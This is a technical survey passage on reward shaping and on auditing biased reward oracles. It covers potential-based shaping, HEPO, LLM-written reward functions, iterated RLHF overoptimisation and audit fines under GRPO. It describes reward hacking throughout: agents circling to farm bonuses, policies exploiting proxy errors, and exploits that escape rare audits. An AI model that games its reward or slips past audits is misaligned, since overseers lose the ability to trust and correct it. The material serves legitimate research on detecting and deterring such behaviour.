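Ng and colleagues also prove that the potential form is necessary, in a limited sense. For any bonus without this form, some environment and true reward exist for which the bonus makes a suboptimal policy look best. Such a bonus can still be harmless in a particular task, as the plain progress bonus is at γ = 0.99. The theorem matters to developers who want a guarantee without knowing how the environment works. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that potential-based shaping remains the only safe additive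 change even with certain kinds of knowledge about the environment's dynamics. For undiscounted tasks, course slides from Brown University (2024) state the condition as a requirement that the bonuses around any loop add up to zero.

### Why the guarantee may not save time

A potential that preserves the best policy can still slow learning. Wiewiora (2003) proves in *Potential-based shaping and Q-value initialization are equivalent* that a learner that keeps a table of action values behaves as if it had no shaping but had started with every estimate in state s higher by Φ(s). This holds for the usual ways of choosing actions, which depend only on the differences between estimates in a state. A bad potential therefore has the same effect as bad initial estimates, which the learner has to correct.

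The ideal guess is the optimal value V\*, because the shaped reward of each action is then its optimal advantage on average, and the learner can choose well by looking only at the next reward. If the potentials in Klassen's example are instead 9, 6, 3 and 0, with the goal also at 0, each of the first three steps forward earns −4 and a step back earns 2. The direct ride is still the best policy, with a shaped return of 97 − 9 = 88, but the learner has to look several steps ahead to see this.

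Shaping also preserves every local optimum, because it changes the value of every policy by the same amount. In the earlier left-or-right task, a plain bonus of 1.5 for going right got the learner out of a local optimum. With a potential of 1.5 on the right, the learner gains 1.5 when it goes there and loses it when the task ends. Right-then-0 is still worth 0, so a learner that compares whole runs stays on the left.

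### Fading the advice out

Advice often comes in a form that is not a potential, such as a point for every move a teacher approves of. A 2015 method called dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA) was meant to handle any advice by learning a potential from it during training. Its inventors claimed that the best policy would stay the same if the learned potential started at zero.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found a flaw in the proof. DPBA's potential depends on the action as well as the state. The shaping terms telescope, so shaping lowers the value of action a at time t by the current potential, Φₜ(s, a), not by the potential's initial value of zero. This amount differs between actions, so it can change which one looks best. In the long run, Φ approaches minus the expected sum of future advice, so subtracting it has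 the same effect as adding the advice directly to the reward.

Behboudian and colleagues tested this on a two-by-two grid with a teacher who rewarded moves away from the goal. DPBA did not converge to the best policy, even with more exploration. A corrected version that adds Φₜ(s, a) back before choosing an action did converge. But when the teacher rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected version learned more slowly than a learner with no advice.

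Their own method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), keeps the advice out of the reward. The learner estimates two quantities for each action: Q(s, a), the value under the true reward, and G(s, a), the sum of future advice. It then picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + ξ · G(s, a),

where ξ falls from 1 to 0 during training. In the example with answers A and B, advice that adds 0.7 to B for its length gives B a score of 0.4 + 0.7ξ, compared with 0.8 for A. The learner switches to A once ξ drops below about 0.57, provided that it has learned the true rewards of both answers.

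Once ξ reaches zero, the learner chooses actions by the true reward alone. If it explores enough and has time to learn, it ends at the same policy as a learner that never had advice. In the experiments, PIES reached the best policy despite the bad teacher. With good advice, it learned faster than the unaided learner on a larger grid and at balancing a pole on a cart.

Choosing how fast to fade the advice was easier in these tests than it would be in practice. On the small grid, Behboudian and colleagues tried several speeds, then faded bad advice over 5 episodes and good advice over 50. A developer who doesn't know whether the advice is good has to guess, and fading bad advice slowly wastes training.

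### Planning less far ahead

Shaping on its own doesn't shorten the horizon over which the learner has to plan. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, replace part of the distant future with a heuristic h(s), which guesses the best value obtainable from state s. Their method, HuRL, uses a mixing coefficient λ between 0 and 1:

new reward = true reward + (1 − λ)γ · expected h(next state),
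new discount factor = λγ.

At λ = 0, the learner looks one step ahead and uses h to estimate the value of everything after that. At λ = 1, it solves the original problem. HuRL starts with a lower λ and raises it towards 1, so the heuristic's influence fades as the horizon grows.

The task with left and right shows how the heuristic's bias disappears as λ increases. The best second choice earns 1 on the left and 2 on the right. Suppose h is correct on the left but only 0.8 on the right, and the learner solves the problem exactly for each λ. Leaving out a common factor of γ, going left is worth 1 and going right is worth 0.8(1 − λ) + 2λ. The learner goes left at λ = 0 but goes right once λ exceeds 1/6. If h is −3 on the right, λ must exceed 0.8 before the learner goes right.

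Cheng and colleagues prove that a policy's total loss is the sum of a bias and a learning error. The bias comes from solving a modified problem, and the learning error from solving it imperfectly with limited data. A low λ makes the problem easier to learn but increases the possible bias. If h is within ε of V\* in every state, after adding a constant if necessary, the bias is at most

((1 − λγ)/(1 − γ))² · ε.

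With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this limit is about 3 at λ = 0.5 and 0.36 at λ = 0.9. At λ = 1 the actual bias is zero, although the formula still gives a limit of 0.1.

The direction of the heuristic's errors matters too. An overrated state can attract the learner even if the best policy never visits it, but underrating such a state does no harm. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend cautious heuristics. They call a heuristic h improvable if every state has an action whose immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of h at the next state is at least the value of h at the current state. The value function of any policy, even a poor one, satisfies this. For improvable heuristics, their bound on the bias depends only on how much h underrates the states that the best policy visits.

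A weaker policy can supply a better heuristic than a stronger one. On a chain of ten states, Cheng and colleagues tested the values of a random policy and a short-sighted policy as heuristics. The random policy earned less from the start, but its values followed the same trend as V\*, and HuRL found the best policy with λ at 0.5 or below. With the short-sighted policy's values, HuRL failed at λ = 0.5 and succeeded only as λ approached 1.

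In simulated robot tasks, HuRL generally learned faster than the same algorithm without a heuristic. The gain was minor in one task, and in another HuRL may have settled in a worse local optimum. Potential-based shaping did worse than no shaping. Cheng and colleagues suggest this was because it changed the scale of the rewards, to which the algorithm is sensitive, without shortening the horizon. On a hopping task, the best schedule kept λ close to 0.95 throughout, and performance fell when λ was above 0.98. With limited training, accepting some bias can therefore give a better policy than trying to remove it entirely.

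### Requiring an improvement on the heuristic policy

Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, give up the guarantee of an unchanged best policy. In difficult robot tasks, a policy trained only on a well-designed heuristic often beats one trained only on the true reward. They therefore use the heuristic policy as the standard to beat. Let J be a policy's expected true reward, H its expected heuristic reward and π_H a policy trained on the heuristic alone. Their method, heuristic-enhanced policy optimization (HEPO), aims to

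maximise J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H).

It trains both policies together. In each round, the algorithm does the following:

1. It collects half of the runs with π and half with π_H.
2. It updates π on (1 + α) times the true reward plus the heuristic reward, using all the runs.
3. It updates π_H on the heuristic reward, using the same runs.
4. It raises α if π earns less true reward than π_H, and lowers α, though never below zero, if π earns more.

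The weight on the true reward therefore rises when the heuristic makes π worse. Developers don't have to tune a fixed weight by hand, but the algorithm needs the true reward on all its runs, which may be impossible if each true judgement costs money.

Lee and colleagues state that HEPO has no theoretical guarantee of converging to the best policy. The answers A, B and C show why. Suppose the heuristic reward is 0.7 for B and 0 for the others, so π_H chooses B and earns a true reward of 0.4. If α starts at 1, π chooses A, which scores 1.6 to B's 1.5. But A earns more true reward than π_H does, so α falls, and below 0.75 π switches to B. Both policies then earn the same true reward, so α stops changing and the regret stays at 0.4. B solves HEPO's problem exactly, because it satisfies the constraint and has the highest sum of true and heuristic reward, 1.1.

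HEPO's predecessor, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), requires π to do at least as well as a reference policy trained only on the true reward. If the reference policy has found A, only A satisfies this constraint, so EIPO can recover the best policy when the reference is optimal. But when the true reward is too sparse to learn from, the reference policy is weak and the constraint is easy to satisfy.

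Lee and colleagues compared the methods on 29 simulated robot tasks, using the heuristic rewards supplied by the benchmarks. HEPO had a 62% chance of beating the heuristic policy, where 50% would mean no difference. EIPO and HuRL beat training on the true reward alone but did not beat the heuristic policy. Potential-based shaping did not improve on training with the true reward alone.

They then asked twelve graduate students to write heuristic rewards for a robot arm that has to open a cabinet. Two of the students reversed a sign, so the robot earned reward for moving away from the cabinet. Half-finished or mistaken heuristics like these are common in practice. In the table, a score of 1 means the policy performed as well as one trained on the benchmark's carefully designed heuristic, and each score is the average of the middle half of the runs.

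| Method | Score with the students' heuristics | Chance of beating the heuristic alone |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic alone | 0.44 | 50% |
| HuRL | 0.00 | 33% |
| Potential-based shaping | 0.00 | 22% |
| HEPO | 0.94 | 73% |

HEPO did significantly better than the heuristic alone for nine of the twelve rewards. The comparison is less fair to the other two methods, because Lee and colleagues used the reward for a single step both as the potential for shaping and in place of the estimate of long-term value that HuRL requires. The zeros don't contradict the theorem about shaping, which concerns the best policy and not what a learner reaches in a limited time.

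### Rewards written by language models

Developers now also ask language models to write heuristic rewards as code. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines such rewards in small grid worlds where the agent has to fetch keys, open doors or avoid lava. The rewards are not potential-based, so they aren't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

The most damaging failure, which Wang and colleagues call reward flooding, resembles the circling bicycle. In a task called DoorKey-8×8, one generated reward function gave a bonus of 0.02 for every forward move. The agent walked in circles to collect it and reached the goal only about 5% of the time. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, collecting 0.02 at every step forever adds up to 2, twice as much as an immediate reward of 1. Other functions used the environment's interface incorrectly, for example by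 mixing up the numbers that stand for actions. More rarely, the bonus was too small to guide the agent. Giving a bonus only once stops the agent from collecting it repeatedly, but it can still change which policy is best.

Wang and colleagues repair a function by briefly training an agent on it and checking for warning signs, such as a high average reward with a success rate below 20%. They then return the code to the language model with the results and any warnings, and repeat the process up to three times. The table gives success rates after full training.

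| Task | True reward only | First attempt | After repairs | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The heuristics helped a lot on the first two tasks but lowered the average on the last two, even after repairs. On DoorKey-8×8, most of the variation came from which function the language model wrote rather than from randomness in the agent's training.

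The repaired functions also had an advantage because their prompts included a general list of common failures. With this list but no specific warnings, repairs reached 87.6% success on DoorKey-8×8 and 70.7% on KeyCorridor. With neither, they reached 68.6% and 11.5%. In a stricter test, Wang and colleagues gave the first attempt the same list and a full description of the interface. Repairs then raised success on KeyCorridor from 84.2% to 99.9% with Claude Opus 5 but lowered it from 52.1% to 46.5% with Claude Haiku 4.5. None of the six comparisons across models and tasks was significant after correction for multiple tests. Much of the benefit may therefore come from telling the model in advance what to avoid.

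The warnings can also be wrong. Simulated running and hopping have no success criterion, so the program recorded a success rate of zero while the average reward was around 2,000. In every round, it reported that the agent was exploiting the heuristic, and the language model removed parts of the reward that worked. On the hopping task, agents trained on the resulting functions scored 525, compared with 882 for agents given the same number of episodes with the environment's own reward. A check based on whether rewards were rising or falling stopped the false alarms but did not reliably improve performance.

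## How many correct labels does it take to undo a bias?

HEPO needs the true reward on every run. When each true judgement takes an expert's time, a learner can get only a few such audits, alongside many easily obtained labels from a biased oracle. For a fixed set of options, standard statistics gives how many audits are enough to find the best one.

If A and B are single answers with fixed true rewards, auditing each once shows which is better. The number of audits matters when A and B are policies, because the quality of a policy's answers varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose policy A has an average true reward of 0.8 and policy B has one of 0.4, but the oracle gives their answers average scores of 0.8 and 1.1 because it overrates B's long answers.

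### Correcting the average

The learner audits each answer at random with probability p. If the proxy score is F and the audit returns Y, the corrected score is

F + (Y − F)/p if the learner audits the answer, and F if it does not.

Dividing by p lets each audited answer stand for 1/p answers. The expected corrected score is

(1 − p) · F + p · (F + (Y − F)/p) = Y,

so the correction is unbiased however bad the proxy is. Take an answer from B with F = 1.1 and Y = 0.4, and let p be 10%. Nine times in ten the corrected score is 1.1, and once in ten it is 1.1 − 7 = −5.9. The mean is 0.99 − 0.59 = 0.4, the true value.

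This correction adds variance, which for a single answer equals (Y − F)² · (1 − p)/p. The table shows how this variance grows as audits become rarer, if every answer from B has the same error of 0.7.

| Chance of an audit | Corrected score after an audit | Standard deviation | Standard error of the average over 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.02 |
| 10% | −5.9 | 2.1 | 0.07 |
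| 1% | −68.9 | 7.0 | 0.22 |

At 10%, the learner would do better to discard the proxy's scores. The average of 100 audited ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 has a standard error of at most 0.05. In this simple form, the correction improves on using the audits alone only if the proxy's mean squared error is smaller than the variance of the true rewards.

Most of the spread in the table comes from chance variation in the number of audits. When every answer is equally likely to be audited, the learner can easily correct for this by dividing the total error by the actual number of audits instead of the expected number. An error that is always 0.7 then cancels exactly, even with a single audit. The learner needs more audits when the error varies unpredictably from answer to answer.

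### Telling A from B

Hoeffding's inequality gives a safe number of audits however the ratings are distributed within their range. For n independent numbers in a range of width R, the chance that their average is at least t below its expected value is at most e^(−2nt²/R²).

Suppose the learner has no cheap labels and audits one answer from each policy on n random prompts. If ratings run from 0 to 1, A's rating minus B's lies between −1 and 1, so the range R is 2. The expected difference is 0.4. B looks at least as good as A only if the average difference falls at least 0.4 below its expected value, which has a probability of at most e^(−0.08n). This bound drops below 5% at n = 38 pairs, or 76 ratings.

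The learner needs more audits when the correct comparisons are noisy. If the auditor prefers A 59.9% of the time, as the unbiased Bradley–Terry oracle does, then R is 1, t is 0.099, and the learner needs 154 comparisons. This bound is conservative, since about 67 comparisons would give the right majority 95% of the time.

| Margin | Pairs of ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 38 | 154 |
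| 0.2 | 150 | 604 |
| 0.1 | 600 | 2,401 |
| 0.04 | 3,745 | 14,983 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of pairs needed. Raising the confidence level has a smaller effect. At a margin of 0.4, going from 95% to 99% confidence increases the number of pairs from 38 to 58.

### When cheap labels save audits

Cheap labels reduce these numbers to the extent that they predict the correct ones. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, derives a sample-size formula for studies in which a language model rates everything and people rate a random part. Let n\* be the number of human ratings that would be enough on their own, N the number of model ratings, and ρ² the share of the variance in human ratings that the model's ratings predict. Solving the formula for the number of human ratings gives

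n = N / (1 + (N/n\* − 1)/(1 − ρ²)).

With n\* = 200 and ρ² = 0.7, the study needs 92 human ratings if the model rates 400 items and 65 if it rates 2,000. The number never falls below n\*(1 − ρ²), which is 60 here, however many items the model rates. With ρ² = 0.1 the minimum is 180, so a poor judge reduces the number of human ratings needed by at most 10%.

The formula has no term for the model's average bias because the human ratings remove it. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tests this by making model judges worse in three ways: shifting all their scores upwards, making their errors strongly correlated, and reversing their response to quality on about 8% of the items. The confidence intervals stayed valid each time, because their validity depends on the random choice of audits, not on the judges' accuracy. The paper's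 method still needed the fewest human labels of the methods compared.

Developers more often check a model's agreement with experts on a convenient sample, then drop the experts and rely on the model. Kim objects that high agreement does not show that the model and the experts are rating the same thing. In one study that Kim cites, agreement also ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of empathic communication.

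*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends choosing the audited items at random, collecting at least 30 human labels per condition, and tuning the judge only on other data. A judge tuned on the audited items would look more accurate there than elsewhere, so the correction would be too small. For judges that only pass or fail an answer, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) identifies the combinations of error rates and true pass rate for which a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than human ratings alone, and the judge's labels are worth using only in those cases.

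Auditing more where the judge is less reliable slightly reduces the number of audits needed. Suppose ρ² is 0.8 on one half of 1,000 items and 0.3 on the other, with n\* = 200. Kim's best design uses 33 audits on the first half and 61 on the second, 94 in all, while auditing both halves at the same rate takes about 101. Across the cases Kim examines, the reduction is at most 12.9%.

### Training on corrected labels

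Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, build the correction into the training of a language model. They have a large set of comparisons labelled by a model judge and a small set labelled by people. The judge labels the small set as well, so those comparisons have both labels. Their first method, debiased direct preference optimisation (DDPO), minimises

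(loss on the judge's labels) − (weighted average of: loss with the judge's label − loss with the person's label),

where the weighted average covers the comparisons with both labels.

In the earlier example with single answers A and B, the judge that adds 0.7 for length prefers A 42.6% of the time, while people prefer it 59.9% of the time. The expected loss depends linearly on the share of labels for A, so the correction subtracts the judge's error of 42.6 − 59.9 = −17.3 percentage points and brings the share to 59.9%. The fitted difference between A and B goes from −0.3 back to 0.4.

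The weights matter when the answers people labelled came from a different source than the large set's, such as an older model. Each comparison's weight is the chance that the large set's source would produce both answers, divided by the chance that the small set's source would. If long answers make up 40% of the large set and 10% of the small one, a pair of typical long answers gets a weight of about 4 × 4 = 16.

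This requires overlap, meaning that every kind of answer in the large set has a reasonable chance of appearing in the small one. The weights adjust only for differences in the answers, so the method doesn't correct for differences in the prompts, such as when people label mainly easy ones. Xia and colleagues also assume independent human labels, the Bradley–Terry formula, and a policy class that can express the true reward.

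Under these assumptions, the regret of the learned policy, compared with the one that unlimited human labels would produce, is at most of the order of

√(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν · (error in the weights).

N and n are the sizes of the large and small sets, v measures the complexity of the policy class, and ν is the rate at which the judge and people disagree. The bound as written here omits a factor that grows as the penalty τ or the overlap shrinks. If the weights are exact, the whole bound goes to zero with more data even though the judge's bias stays the same, which was impossible with biased labels alone.

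The middle term suggests that a judge who disagrees with people half as often needs half as many human labels. But ν includes noise as well as bias. On A and B, the biased judge disagrees with a person 51% of the time, and an unbiased second person would disagree 48% of the time. Even a perfect judge has a high ν on close comparisons, so the saving in labels comes mainly from clear-cut ones.

A second method, debiased identity preference optimisation (DIPO), does not use the Bradley–Terry formula. It uses the judge to estimate how often the current policy's answers would beat a reference model's, then subtracts the judge's average error on the human-labelled pairs. Its regret bound multiplies errors in the weights by errors in the judge's preferences, so a mistake in one does little harm if the other is nearly right. However, the theorem also assumes that the judge's error goes to zero, so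 it does not cover a judge with a lasting bias.

In the main experiments, Xia and colleagues reversed 40% of the labels at random and then restored the correct label on 20% of the pairs. A fourth test used a small language model as the judge and a larger one in place of people, and the two models agreed on 62% of the pairs. Where there were two randomness settings, the table gives win rates at the lower one. Win rates are against the starting model in the sentiment task and against reference answers in the others.

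| Task | Labels simply mixed | DDPO | All labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, weaker model as judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

DDPO recovers most of what simple mixing loses, but only the last row tests bias. The other rows reverse 40% of labels at random, which adds noise but still leaves the better answer with a majority. In the last row, the model that stood in for people also scored the results. The comparisons also lack a policy trained on only the correct 20% of labels, so they show that correcting the unreliable labels works better than trusting them, but not that it works better than leaving them out.

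DIPO's gains were smaller. On summaries with reversed labels, it won 71.7% of the time, compared with 66.2% for its uncorrected counterpart and 73.1% for an existing offline method without correction. Giving the human labels extra weight raised DIPO's win rate to 77.6%.

### Choosing the best of several systems

A learner that chooses its audits as it goes can concentrate them on the options that could still be the best. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a manager choosing among several versions of a service, such as customer support chatbots. A model judge scores every conversation at a cost of 1, and an expert audit costs 20.

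Ao and colleagues use a version of the two-world argument to prove that, for any method that uses only the judge's scores, there is a case in which it picks the wrong system at least half the time.

The theorem's second part shows that audits can mislead too. Suppose the judge's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the manager audits every conversation that scores above 0.5 but only 10% of the others. System 1's true score always equals the judge's score. System 2's true score is 1 when the judge's score is 0.5 or lower, and 1 minus the judge's score otherwise.

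| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True average | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| Plain average of the audited scores | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Average with each audit weighted by 1/p | 0.50 | 0.625 |

Every audit is correct, but the plain average makes the worse system look far better, and more audits only make the manager more confident in the wrong ranking. Weighting each audit by 1/p, where p is the chance that the conversation was audited, corrects this because each audit of a low-scoring conversation then counts for ten conversations. That chance may depend on anything visible beforehand, including the judge's score, but the manager has to record it and keep it above zero.

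Their algorithm, PP-LUCB, repeats these steps:

1. It computes each system's corrected average and a confidence interval that remains valid however often the manager checks it.
2. It tests the current leader and the rival with the highest upper limit on one new conversation each.
3. It audits each conversation with a probability proportional to the typical size of the judge's errors on similar ones, subject to a minimum.
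4. It stops when the leader's lower limit is above every rival's upper limit.

For a given number of audits, the proportional rule in step 3 gives the most precise average. If the variance of the judge's errors is 0.25 on one type of conversation and 0.05 on another, the rule sets the audit rate for the first type at √5 (about 2.2) times the rate for the second. In a simulation with these values, the rule cut total cost by 21% when the algorithm knew the variances, but by only 8% when it had to learn them from audits.

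Other simulations used four systems with true averages from 0.4 to 0.7 and a judge that added 0.1 to every score. Adaptive audits cost 48–50% less than audits at a uniform rate (for example, 809 units instead of 1,552). In a separate comparison with a fixed audit rate, the saving was about 10%.

The paper's main result is a 90% reduction in auditing on a support-ticket task, where the algorithm found the best of three systems in all 40 trials. The reduction is 90% because the algorithm audits a fixed 10% of comparisons, while the baseline audits all of them. The best system also led by a wide margin of 0.17. Among six chatbots that were more closely matched, the algorithm found the best one in 32% of trials, and in 45% when half of the comparisons were audited.

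The formal guarantee is harder to reach than these trials suggest. By the paper's formula, the interval around a system's average would still be wider than ±3 on a scale from 0 to 1 after all 200 evaluations in the support-ticket task, even if all of them went to that system. In the 40 correct choices, the right system was therefore ahead, but the algorithm had not proved it with 95% confidence. The simulations also stopped too early for intervals this wide, so they apparently used a less cautious rule. The intervals are wide mostly because they allow for the largest possible value of 1/p, and in the worst case halving the minimum audit rate quadruples the number of evaluations needed.

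### Wrong audits and uneven biases

The correction moves each average to whatever the auditors report. If auditors overrate B by 0.5, its corrected average is 0.9 and B beats A again. Random mistakes only raise the number of audits needed. If auditors reverse one comparison in ten, A's share falls from 59.9% to 57.9%, and the number of comparisons needed rises from 154 to about 240.

Real auditors make mistakes. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) compares the labels of trained online content reviewers with labels settled by subject experts. On a score that combines missed violations and false alarms, a majority vote of three reviewers did better than a single reviewer by 3.4 points in one policy area and 2.7 in another. Ao and colleagues treat audits as correct and leave to future work auditors who have consistent preferences, such as for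 a certain writing style.

Biases that differ by situation are harmless when the learner must choose one option for all prompts, because only the averages matter. A policy that can choose separately for each kind of prompt needs the options ranked correctly within each kind. Suppose there are 100 kinds, each with a margin of 0.4 and an unrelated bias. To be 95% confident about all of them, the learner can allow only a 0.05% chance of error on each. That takes about 95 pairs of ratings per kind, or 9,500 in total, compared with 38 for a single choice.

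It takes even fewer correct labels if the biases have a common cause. If a single length bonus explains the oracle's errors on every kind of prompt, auditing a few kinds is enough to estimate it for the rest. This relies on a model of the mistakes, which may be wrong for the kinds of prompt that nobody audited.

### Mistakes that sampling misses

Random audits often miss rare errors. If a mistake affects a share q of the answers, the learner needs about 3/q random audits for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a mistake that affects one answer in a thousand, that is about 3,000 audits.

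Choosing where to look for an oracle's mistakes can help a great deal or not at all, depending on how they are hidden. In *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) analyse a related problem, in which an auditor tries to identify which of M equally rewarded policies a trained policy is by asking what it would do in chosen states. These queries reveal the policy's actions, not true rewards, but their counting argument also applies to the search for an oracle's mistakes.

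In the hard case, a task splits at random into M branches. Each candidate policy behaves unusually on one branch of its own and like all the others elsewhere. A query on a branch therefore either identifies the policy or rules out a single candidate. More generally, if no query can set more than b candidates apart from the usual response, the chance of naming the right policy after n queries is at most

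(nb + 1)/M.

With b = 1 and M = 1,024, the auditor needs 921 queries for a 90% chance of success. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of yes-or-no facts needed to tell the candidate policies apart. Ten such facts distinguish 1,024 policies, and each additional fact doubles the number of queries.

The search can be easy even when there are many candidates. On an 8 × 8 grid, there are 3,432 shortest routes from one corner to the opposite one, all with the same reward. An auditor can find the policy's whole route in 14 queries by asking for its move at the start, following it to the next square and asking again. The first answer eliminates half of the routes, whereas a query in the branching task usually eliminates only one.

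Noise increases the number of queries needed in the hard case. Suppose the auditor sees only one randomly chosen action per query, and in one of 64 states the unusual policy takes a certain action 54% of the time instead of 50%. Detecting this difference takes on the order of 40,000 queries, based on Shihab and colleagues' bound.

If a judge is wrong on only one of 1,024 kinds of prompt, an audit of any other kind shows no error, so b is again 1 and finding the faulty kind takes hundreds of audits, even if the audits are noise-free. But if all kinds are equally common and rewards lie between 0 and 1, missing it adds less than 0.001 to average regret. The loss is larger when the stakes on that kind of prompt are unusually high. Overrating a rare type of answer is more dangerous than misjudging a rare type of prompt, because optimisation can make the answer common after the audits end.

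## Do repeated audits during training keep the policy on the intended objective?

Audits measure how good the current policy's answers are, but training changes which answers the policy gives. If the policy rarely gives an answer that the proxy overrates, audits before training can miss it. Training can then make it the policy's usual answer, at which point a single audit would almost certainly find it. Auditing again therefore helps. But after developers correct the proxy, the policy moves towards whatever the new proxy overrates, and the earlier audits may not have covered that either.

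### Retraining the proxy in rounds

Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave the standard description of overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxies on its labels. As a policy optimised a proxy, the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward levelled off and eventually fell. A common remedy for this overoptimisation is iterated RLHF, in which developers collect new labels on the current policy's answers, retrain the proxy and optimise the policy again.

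Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, followed this process for four rounds. Each round has four steps:

1. The current policy, a language model with 410 million parameters, writes pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions.
2. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters picks the better answer in each pair.
3. A new proxy with 70 million parameters trains on these labels, always from the same starting point.
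4. A policy trains against the proxy for 6,000 steps.

After one round, policies with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of more than about 200 nats from the original model had negative gold scores. After four rounds, policies at the same distance still had positive scores, provided each round restarted from the original model.

The results depended heavily on what developers carried over from one round to the next. Keeping the labels from all rounds worked best, although the last proxy then had four times as many labels as the first. Using only the newest labels helped less but still clearly beat a single round, so part of the benefit comes from having fresh labels, not just more of them. Averaging the proxies from all rounds was no better than using the latest one, except with larger proxies. Continuing from the previous round's policy was risky because policies that had overoptimised early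 often could not recover. With one such design, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

The gains shrank after three rounds for most designs, and every design still showed some overoptimisation after four. In each round, the proxy's scores also diverged from the gold scores again once the policy had moved far from the answers that the gold model had labelled.

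The gold model supplied both the labels and the final scores, so every label was correct by the study's standard. The proxy's errors came from its limited data and size. Fresh labels from a biased oracle would not have removed the oracle's bias.

### When retraining preserves the error

Retraining can fail even if every label is correct. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes a feedback loop, called alignment collapse, in which the policy exploits the proxy's mistakes and then produces data that reinforce them.

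For example, suppose the proxy scores an answer by multiplying its length by a single weight. Answer A has length 1 and a true reward of 0.8, and answer B has length 2 and a true reward of 0.4. Each retraining fits the weight to the true rewards of the policy's recent answers by least squares.

| Answers used for retraining | Proxy score of A | Proxy score of B |
|---|---|---|
| A and B equally often | 0.32 | 0.64 |
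| Only A | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| Only B | 0.20 | 0.40 |

B has the higher score in every row, so the policy moves to B and stays there. By then the proxy scores B correctly, and an audit of the policy's answers would find no error. The proxy still scores A incorrectly, but the audit would miss this because the policy no longer gives A.

Gauthier and colleagues treat the process as a game in which the policy moves first and the proxy responds by retraining. A policy that took this response into account would maximise an effective reward:

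effective reward = proxy score + effect of the answer on future scores.

The second term measures how the policy's average score would change if the answer had a little more weight in the retraining data. When the policy gives A and B equally often, more data on A would raise the fitted weight and more data on B would lower it. The term is about +0.29 for A and −0.29 for B, which makes the effective rewards 0.61 for A and 0.35 for B, so A now ranks first. In general, the term discounts answers that the proxy overrates, because retraining on them would expose the error.

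Standard training ignores this term. The proposed remedy, foresighted policy optimization, adds an approximation of the term as a penalty during policy training. Gauthier and colleagues report that the method prevented collapse in small controlled tasks and in training with Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters. The theory assumes that the proxy's training loss has a single minimum and that retraining nearly reaches it between policy updates, which is doubtful for large neural networks. It also relies on correct new labels, since biased labels would not expose the overrating.

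The two studies are compatible. In small tests, Gauthier and colleagues found collapse particularly likely when the proxy was too simple to represent the true reward, as in the example. Keeping old labels on A would not help there, because no weight on length can rank A first. A proxy that also measures quality could be fitted to those labels, which may be why keeping all the data worked so well for Wolf and colleagues.

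### When an exploit stops paying

Instead of retraining the proxy, developers can use audits to change the reward of individual answers. Call a wrong answer that the cheap check accepts an exploit. Suppose an exploit earns 1 if nobody audits it and −F if an audit catches it, which happens with probability p. Its average reward is

(1 − p) − pF,

so it pays on average when (1 − p) exceeds pF. With an audit rate of 5%, the fine F must be more than 19 to make the average negative.

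The expected reward from exploiting should be compared with zero only if the policy would otherwise earn nothing. If an honest attempt earns 0.8 on average, a fine above 3 is enough at the same audit rate. If honest attempts succeed only 10% of the time, the fine must be above 17. Exploits are therefore hardest to deter on problems the policy can't yet solve.

Rare audits with large fines can impose the same average penalty as frequent audits with small ones, but they give the learner a much noisier signal. In the table, the fine always brings the exploit's average reward to zero.

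| Audit rate | Fine | Standard deviation of the reward | Chance that 50 exploits all escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 7.0 | 36% |
| 5% | 19 | 4.4 | 8% |
| 20% | 4 | 2.0 | about 0.001% |

At an audit rate of 2%, the policy may produce dozens of exploits that earn the full reward before an audit catches one, and training reinforces all of them. The penalty for the caught exploit then dominates the update and also makes harmless features of that answer, such as its topic or wording, less likely. These effects would average out with unlimited data and tiny update steps, but the policy changes before it has received enough penalties for that.

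Some algorithms also limit the effect of large fines. GRPO reinforces each answer in proportion to its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Li, Wang and colleagues show in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) that in a group of K answers no advantage can fall below −(K − 1)/√K. With eight answers the limit is about −2.5, however large the fine. As the fine on one answer grows, the advantages of the other seven approach about +0.35, even for uncaught exploits. A fine of 49 therefore deters little more than a fine of 19, so rare audits with large fines lose some of their effect even on average.

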